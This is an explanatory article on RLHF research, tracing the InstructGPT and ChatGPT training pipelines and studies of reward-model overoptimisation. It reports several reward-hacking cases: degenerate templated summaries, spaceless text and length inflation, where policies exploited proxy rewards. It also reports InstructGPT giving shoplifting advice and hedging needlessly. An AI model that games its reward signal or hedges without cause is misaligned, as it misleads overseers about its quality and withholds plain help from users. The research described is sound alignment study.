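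At about 250 nats from the supervised model, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???", followed by a profane demand for a change of policy. In the summary of a post about a broken fridge, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair. Other summaries followed much the same template, often ending in "pls halp", though they still gave the gist of each post. The policy had collapsed onto one way of writing and was producing text unlike any the labelers had seen when the reward model was trained, both of which the penalty was meant to prevent.

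The final reward model was trained on about 17,000 more comparisons, many of them between summaries from policies optimised against the earlier version. These should have corrected some of the earlier version's mistakes. But the published curve for PPO covers only the earlier version, so it is unclear how much the new labels helped.

The KL penalty can fail even at its usual strength. Huang and colleagues trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, keeping $\beta$ at 0.05. Larger models again produced better summaries, and GPT-3.5, which stood in for human judges, preferred those of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the smallest models drifted about 50 and 85 nats from their starting point and wrote summaries without spaces between words, which GPT-3.5 preferred less than 20% of the time. Both runs had received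 a higher reward than the others even after the KL penalty was subtracted, so the optimiser had succeeded in raising the score it was set to maximise.

### The missing baseline

The 61% against 43% comparison is between a model trained using thousands of hours of closely supervised labelling and models trained to imitate whatever Reddit users had written, so they differ in the quality and cost of their data as well as in method. A fair test would have paid the same labellers to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, then fine-tuned a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they could not afford it. OpenAI argues that feedback is more cost-effective than training a larger model, since a small model with feedback beat a much larger one without it. But that argument covers only the cost of computing and leaves out the cost of labelling, which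 was a large part of the total.

Later experiments only partly answer the question. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divided fixed budgets of up to 20,000 examples between SFT and comparisons, and for summarisation it used these same Reddit summaries and OpenAI's comparisons. Below 1,000 examples, spending everything on SFT worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to spend most of the budget on comparisons. For example, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. This supports OpenAI's choice. However, the experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and this test assumed that a written summary and a comparison cost the same. The written summaries were still the Reddit users' own, so the test does not show what better ones would have achieved.

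In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data by cost in dollars. For summarisation, synthetic data did better at every budget they tried, and $200 to $400 of it was enough for high win rates. They also found that one widely used source of human preferences did much worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the data to matching subjects.

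## InstructGPT and its three training stages, 2022

OpenAI's customers wanted stories, advertisements, answers and lists of ideas as well as summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the 2020 procedure to all these kinds of request at once. They started from GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

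OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default model on the company's API, the interface through which customers' software sends text to a model and gets text back. One example is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same form, beginning with one to explain the theory of gravity. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon and took pictures. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leads, explains in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern, as though the request were text on a random webpage.

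### Prompts from customers

The researchers wanted to train on instructions from customers, but customers seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3 because it did not follow them well. Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained a first model to imitate responses to these prompts and released it for testing in January 2021. Customers who tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, supplied most of the later prompts after OpenAI notified them that it could train on what they typed.

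The researchers removed near-duplicate prompts, limited each customer to about 200, and filtered personal information out of the training set. They also split the data by customer, so no test prompt came from a customer whose prompts were in the training data. Labelers classified 46% of the prompts as open-ended generation, such as writing a story, 12% as open questions and 11% as brainstorming. Summarisation, the only task in the 2020 work, made up 4%.

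Each of the three training stages had its own set of prompts:

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Supervised fine-tuning

In the first stage, GPT-3 learned to imitate responses that labelers had written. The responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for the labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The researchers also built several prompts from a single instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples, so there were fewer distinct instructions than prompts.

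The researchers trained the model for 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first pass, which is usually a sign to stop. But more passes improved both the reward model's scores and labelers' ratings, so the researchers kept training and chose the final version by its reward-model score.

The conflict probably arose from a weakness of imitation that Stiennon and colleagues had pointed out. The loss penalises harmless changes of wording, whereas the reward model scores the finished response. Choosing by that score meant the reward model already influenced the stage that was supposed to be pure imitation.

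### The reward model

For the second stage, labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. Most responses came from supervised models and some from earlier PPO models. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

At first, OpenAI shuffled all the comparison pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response to a nine-response prompt appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use it for eight separate updates. OpenAI fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element and averaging the usual Bradley–Terry loss over them. The model then scored each of the nine responses once and used the scores in all 36 comparisons. Averaging kept long rankings from outweighing short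 ones. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

Ranking nine responses is a quick way to collect 36 pairs, but they contain less information than 36 separate judgements because the eight choices between neighbours determine the other 28. A ranking also cannot record that a labeler prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$, so the data within each ranking always fit the Bradley–Terry assumption of a single scale, even if the labeler's preferences did not. Labelers also gave each response a mark from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, but the loss used only the ranking.

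A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the responses of all three policies, which had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter model produced equally strong policies. Before PPO began, the researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the labelers' example responses had an average score of 0.

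### PPO, with one response worked through

In the third stage, each episode consisted of one customer prompt, one response and one reward. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, so each of the 31,144 prompts came up about eight times. The policy did not start from the model with 16 passes of supervised training. It started from a separate supervised run with two passes over the labelers' responses and 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. A frozen copy of that model served as the reference policy. The full objective is

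$$\text{objective}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

The first part is the reward with a KL penalty, as in 2020, which preserves variety and keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score. The second part is new. It raises the probability of passages from GPT-3's original training data, the same aim as in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. (This $\gamma$ is a weight, unrelated to the discount factor in PPO, which they did not use.)

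Suppose the policy writes a 60-token answer to a prompt that, like one in the paper, asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. That length and the other numbers in this example are invented, except for the coefficients.

1. The reward model scores the answer 1.50, well above the average labeler-written response.
2. The log probability of the whole answer is −48 under the policy and −60 under the reference policy. The difference is 12 nats, so the policy is about 163,000 times more likely than the reference to write exactly this answer.
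3. The KL penalty is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, leaving a net reward of 1.26.

The penalty applies to each token, while the score of 1.50 is added only at the end. A token with probability 0.60 under the policy and 0.30 under the reference lowers the reward by 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. A token with these probabilities reversed raises it by the same amount. Over the 60 tokens, the net penalty is 0.24.

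If the value function predicted 0.90 before the first token, the net reward was 0.36 higher than predicted, and PPO makes the first token more likely (taking $\lambda$ as 1 for simplicity). If the reward model had scored the answer 1.00, the net reward would have been 0.76, which is 0.14 below the prediction, and PPO would have made that token less likely. If the fourth of the five ideas was useless, the reward doesn't identify it, because its tokens share the final score with those of the good ideas. Only the value function's changing estimates can separate them.

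With $\beta$ at 0.02, a one-point gain in score offsets the penalty for 50 nats of drift. Of the values the researchers tried, those around 0.01 to 0.02 got the highest ratings from labelers. Results were poor with no penalty and with a coefficient of 2.

The pretraining term penalises the policy for getting worse at predicting text from the original training data. Suppose the policy gives a word in that text a probability of 0.25, and an update that suits customers' prompts lowers this to 0.24. The log probability falls by 0.041, and multiplying by 27.8 gives a penalty of 1.13, nearly as much as the net reward for the career answer. This calculation follows the formula literally, summing log probabilities over the passage. If the training code averages over tokens instead, the penalty is far smaller.

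### What labelers preferred

Labelers compared the models' responses to prompts from new customers. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (±3 points).

Some of that margin came from GPT-3's need for prompting to follow instructions. Two authors each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before customers' prompts, and chose the version with the highest reward-model score. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 with this few-shot prompt (one that includes a few examples) was 71% (±4 points). InstructGPT also did well on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, so its advantage did not depend on prompts written for InstructGPT.

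Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. They used about a million examples from each, far more than the 13,000 that labelers had written. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The academic collections focus on tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks accounted for only about 18% of what customers asked for, while generation and brainstorming accounted for 57%.

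Labelers also checked for invented content in tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a given text. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's.

### What PPO added to supervised fine-tuning

All of those figures compare InstructGPT with models that had no training on labelers' responses, so they combine the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. To separate the two, the researchers also compared it with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Labelers preferred InstructGPT in 73% of comparisons, so PPO added a good deal by this measure. The charts in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* give a less uniform picture:

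| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content, closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Truthful and informative answers, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning achieved almost all of the reduction in toxicity and about three quarters of the gain in appropriateness. The supervised model also invented content least often, at a rate of 7.8%, which PPO then more than doubled to 17.2%. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, which makes the increase larger. InstructGPT does invent content half as often as GPT-3, but that improvement came from imitating human demonstrations, and PPO reversed part of it.

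The experiments do not explain why. The supervised model had imitated short responses, which have less room for made-up details. Labelers also put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they ranked the training responses, so a fuller answer with an invented detail could rank above a shorter one without it.

The pattern is the opposite on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. PPO doubled the share of answers that were both true and informative, while imitation did not improve it. According to an automatic grader, the 175-billion-parameter supervised model gave true answers 52% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3, but only 27% of its answers were both true and informative, so about half of its true answers were uninformative. Unlike the larger models, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3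 of the same size.

Part of PPO's 73% win rate may be due to the data. Labelers had written 89% of the prompts for supervised training, whereas customers had written all the test prompts, 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of PPO's. This put the supervised model at a disadvantage on customers' requests. InstructGPT also benefited from rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. For the supervised model, these rankings helped only in choosing a checkpoint. As in 2020, OpenAI did not test how well a supervised model would have done if labelers had spent the same amount of time writing more and better responses.

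### Toxicity and bias

InstructGPT's lower toxicity score in the table applies only when the prompt asks for respectful text. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, many of them rude or violent, and scored the completions with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. When told to be polite and respectful, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 scored 0.233. Without that instruction, their scores were nearly the same, at 0.234 and 0.231. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 only 0.285.

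Labelers who rated completions of 1,729 openings confirmed the first two results. Training had made the model better at following instructions about tone, whatever the tone, and had left its default behaviour about as toxic as before. Labelers rated the supervised model the least toxic, but they also liked its completions least and found that they followed least naturally from the openings, perhaps because some were very short or garbled.

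The researchers measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". If a model gives both sentences the same probability, the entropy of its choice is 1 bit. Entropy falls towards 0 as the model favours one sentence more strongly. On the Winogender pairs, which test gender, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits and InstructGPT 0.737. On the CrowS-Pairs set, which also covers other stereotypes, they averaged 0.410 and 0.413. InstructGPT was therefore about as biased as GPT-3 by this measure.

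Asking for respectful text lowered InstructGPT's entropy on CrowS-Pairs to 0.243 bits, a worse score on this measure of bias. Low entropy shows only that a model strongly prefers one sentence of a pair, which might be the one without the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern and suggest that the instructed models were more certain of their outputs, whether stereotyped or not.

### The alignment tax

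Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some tasks that customers seldom set. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. It matters because people might choose a less aligned model if it does their own task better. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Task | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
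|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or comparison | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing what happens next | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Higher scores are better in every row. The first two rows measure how closely an answer's words match the correct ones, the third is percentage accuracy, and the last is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. PPO alone lost about 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Mixing in pretraining data, as in the version the paper calls InstructGPT, recovered all of the SQuAD loss and most of the translation loss, and did not noticeably change labelers' preferences.

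Adding pretraining data recovered less of the loss when the prompts contained no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised model 15.8, PPO 13.1 and InstructGPT 15.2. Most of the loss came from supervised training, and the pretraining data recovered only 2.1 points. The paper's abstract describes the losses on public datasets as minimal, which fits the table better than this result.

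Increasing the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD. The researchers tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with no pretraining term and with the original GPT-3 as the reference policy. They raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, 100 times its usual value, and the reward fell sharply. Adding the pretraining term with a weight of 20 or more restored both scores and reduced the reward only slightly.

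The two remedies probably differ because they apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference only on responses to customers' prompts. Because all prompts rely on the same parameters, training on these prompts can make the policy much worse at French translation, and the penalty will stay small if few customers ask for translation. A stronger penalty mainly limits what the policy can learn about customers' requests. The pretraining term samples from a much wider range of text, so it also penalizes damage to abilities that customers' prompts hardly use.

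Mixing pretraining data into PPO training has drawbacks. The researchers used eight pretraining passages per PPO episode, which doubled the training time. With four, the model often kept getting worse at predicting pretraining text. When they trained the small model for twice as many episodes, its scores on DROP and SQuAD ended slightly below GPT-3's, even with the pretraining data. They also warned that web text can reinforce behaviour that feedback was meant to remove. The automatic grader for TruthfulQA rated 75% of the largest PPO model's answers true and informative without pretraining data and 69% with it. This is consistent with the warning, although the grader was known to exaggerate PPO's gains.

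### Computing cost

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations per second for a whole day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and PPO with pretraining data took 60, about 12 times as much. Together, the two used less than 2% as much compute as training GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for customers' requests, improving existing models in this way is a better investment than training larger ones. The figures cover only computing, so the comparison again leaves out labelers' pay. OpenAI also uses the figures to argue that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but were hard to bring out with a prompt, because so little training could not have taught it much.

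The models' behaviour outside the training distribution supports this to some extent. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and write a story in French, though the feedback data contained little of either. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting. The evidence is a handful of examples that the researchers picked to illustrate the behaviour. One was a partial failure: asked in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote it in English but twice used the Swedish word for frog, "groda".

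### Whose preferences the models learned

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the example responses, ranked the outputs and did most of the evaluation. The researchers chose them with a screening test, in which candidates had to recognise sensitive text, respond to it with care, and agree with the researchers' labels about 75% of the time. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text about. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

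The labelers agreed with each other in 73% of comparisons. Most comparisons had only one labeler each because of cost, so the data seldom show which prompts labelers would have disagreed on. In those cases, the reward model learned from whichever preference was recorded and averaged over similar cases.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the models had learned only the tastes of the labelers who supplied the training data. A second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than the training labelers did. The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72% accuracy and those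 of the remaining group with 70%, so they were not merely fitting individual quirks. But the second group of labelers came from the same two suppliers as the first, so the results do not show whether people with different backgrounds would have agreed.

The researchers also influenced the training by writing the labelers' instructions and settling borderline cases in a chat room. Customers determined which requests the models were trained on. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in those employees' networks. Labelers saw a prompt without knowing who had sent it or what the answer was for, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim only to have matched the preferences of a specific group for a specific use, not human values in general.

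When ranking responses for training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more, because these were the researchers' main concerns. The researchers left training the models to decline some requests for later work, since it would have required difficult decisions about which requests to decline. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those labelers used to judge the finished policies.

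In one published sample, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical advice. The training labels rewarded answers that were useful to the person asking, which made InstructGPT both more useful and more dangerous than GPT-3.

The instructions probably also caused a smaller fault, which was needless hedging. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that no one could accurately predict the result, and it listed factors such as the density of the ball. The researchers suspect that labelers favoured cautious answers because they had been told to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty). The reward model then learned to score caution highly, and the policy hedged even when the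 answer was obvious.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI says it trained the models that became the API default in January 2022 on the same human feedback as those in the paper, but with a slightly different method. Scale AI, one of the companies that supplied labelers, describes the training of two later models in the family in its post *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* OpenAI trained davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses and on model outputs that people had scored highly, and it trained davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Customers' experience of davinci-002 is therefore evidence for imitating well-chosen outputs, not for reinforcement learning. OpenAI released davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, according to Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles*, and ChatGPT two days later.

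In its post introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) says it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes in how it collected the data. It started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series. For supervised fine-tuning, trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with the help of suggestions from a model. OpenAI then converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue and combined it with these conversations.

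To collect comparisons for the reward model, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times. Because the trainers ranked single messages, the comparisons did not cover how the conversation might have continued after each alternative.

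OpenAI traces several of ChatGPT's faults to this training. ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and partly because of overoptimisation. It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. It also sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. OpenAI says this was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning could also mislead the model by teaching it to imitate answers based on what the trainer knew, when the ideal answer depends on what the model knows.

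## Optimising a reward model too far, from 2022

Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Stiennon and colleagues had measured it in 2020, and OpenAI later blamed it for some of ChatGPT's wordiness. Plotting how quality rises and then falls takes a great many human judgements, because the differences along the curve are small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a model, which made it practical to plot the curve for many reward models.

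### A reward model in place of people

The researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train new reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. These proxies were simplified copies of the gold model, much as an ordinary reward model is a simplified copy of its labelers' preferences.

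The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score. The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained to imitate InstructGPT's example responses. Some runs used PPO, and others used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers set the starting policy's average gold score to 0, so any positive score is an improvement.

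Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward $R$ against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In both, $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. (This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient of earlier sections.)

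For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Rank each response by the fraction $u$ of the policy's responses that it outscores. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, so this is how many times more likely best-of-n is to return that response. Averaging the logarithm gives

$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

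Take invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold reward is then $d - 0.2d^2$:

| Responses drawn (n) | KL, nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Sixteen samples achieve nearly 80% of the possible gain. The reward peaks at about 1,400 samples and then falls slowly, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Best-of-n with these coefficients could waste a lot of computing, but it would hardly ever do worse than no selection, because that would take about 200 billion responses to one prompt.

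PPO isn't slowed in this way, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Under the formula for PPO, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start of training. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), before running an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the new results well.

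### Larger proxies, more data and the KL penalty

With larger proxies, the gold reward rose higher and started to decline later. When each proxy was trained on 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For PPO, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Researchers can therefore estimate the peak gold reward for a proxy before training it.

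More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed no simple rule. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Collecting more comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

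The policy's size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy began with better responses than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger policy might have been expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The researchers compared only these two policy sizes.

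The KL penalty, which earlier work had relied on, raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have worked just as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their settings. PPO also limits each update, which may have had some of the same effect as the penalty.

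As in 2020, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

Any learned score contains errors, and choosing the response with the highest score favours responses whose scores are too high. This explains why the gold reward rises less than the proxy reward, but not why the gold reward falls.

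Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that both follow a normal distribution. Among responses with a proxy score of $c$, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the gold score and the noise both have an average of 0 and equal variances, a proxy score of 4 goes with an average gold score of 2, and a proxy score of 6 with 3. With more noise, the average gold score rises more slowly as the proxy score increases, but it still rises, so selecting for higher proxy scores still helps. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same holds for noise with any distribution, as long as the noise stays within a narrow enough range.

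The measured gold reward did fall, so one of these assumptions must be wrong. The noise might have heavy tails, with occasional enormous errors. The highest proxy scores would then belong mostly to badly misjudged responses, and their average gold score would drop back towards that of an ordinary response. Gao and colleagues favour another explanation, in which the errors depend on the response. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, even in answers far longer than any it has seen. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to failures like this, and the smaller $\beta$ of larger proxies to greater robustness, though they did not test the explanation directly.

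### What a synthetic judge leaves out

Using a gold model leaves out the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. The robot that only appeared to grasp an object would count as a success if the gold model also scored it highly. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

One of the paper's published samples shows the problem on a small scale. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top response was a muddled sentence about a tornado with a gold score of −0.34, which is overoptimisation as the formulas describe it. But among 30,000, the top response was a sentence about a pothole that damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, so by the experiment's own standard it was a better answer than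 the correct one, "A sponge".

The gold model is also more consistent than a group of people. It always gives a response the same score, whereas InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other in about a quarter of comparisons. The proxies had the same architecture as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its mistakes, which would make them look more reliable than they would if measured against people's judgments.

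### Length

Labelers preferred longer summaries, which had inflated the 2020 results by a few points. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from PPO comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and pairs of chat replies in which a model had written one to be better and the other to be worse (RLCD).

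They grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. Any gain within a band had to come from something other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, PPO with learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
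| Win rate over the SFT model, PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bands contained many answers of both kinds. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

The last row comes from a cruder experiment. Singhal and colleagues threw away the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length $L$:

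$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The policies trained only for length did about as well as those trained on human or simulated preferences. The language models that judged the answers in place of people may favour length themselves, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary PPO. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Training for length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy added more description instead. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

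Attempts to remove the length bias had mixed results. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in win rate, but on RLCD the rescaled version won only 41% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Subtracting a length penalty made training fail on two of the three datasets. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, removed the reward model's preference for length but lowered its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. The original model had apparently learned little besides length. However, another change to its training halved the correlation with length without lowering accuracy.

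### Ensembles, demonstrations and fresh labels

If a policy succeeds by exploiting one reward model's mistakes, a second reward model might not make the same ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. They took the mean, or the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

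$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\, \text{Var}_i\big(R_i(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose the five models score one response 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all give a second response 1.2. The first response has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2, because of a single high score that is probably a mistake. The second has the higher minimum score, 1.2 to 0.9, and the higher penalised mean, 1.2 to 1.08 with $\lambda$ at 0.5.

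Coste and colleagues used open models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score over single proxies by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Optimising for the ensemble's lowest score or penalised mean led to no overoptimisation, but optimising for its plain mean did when labels were noisy.

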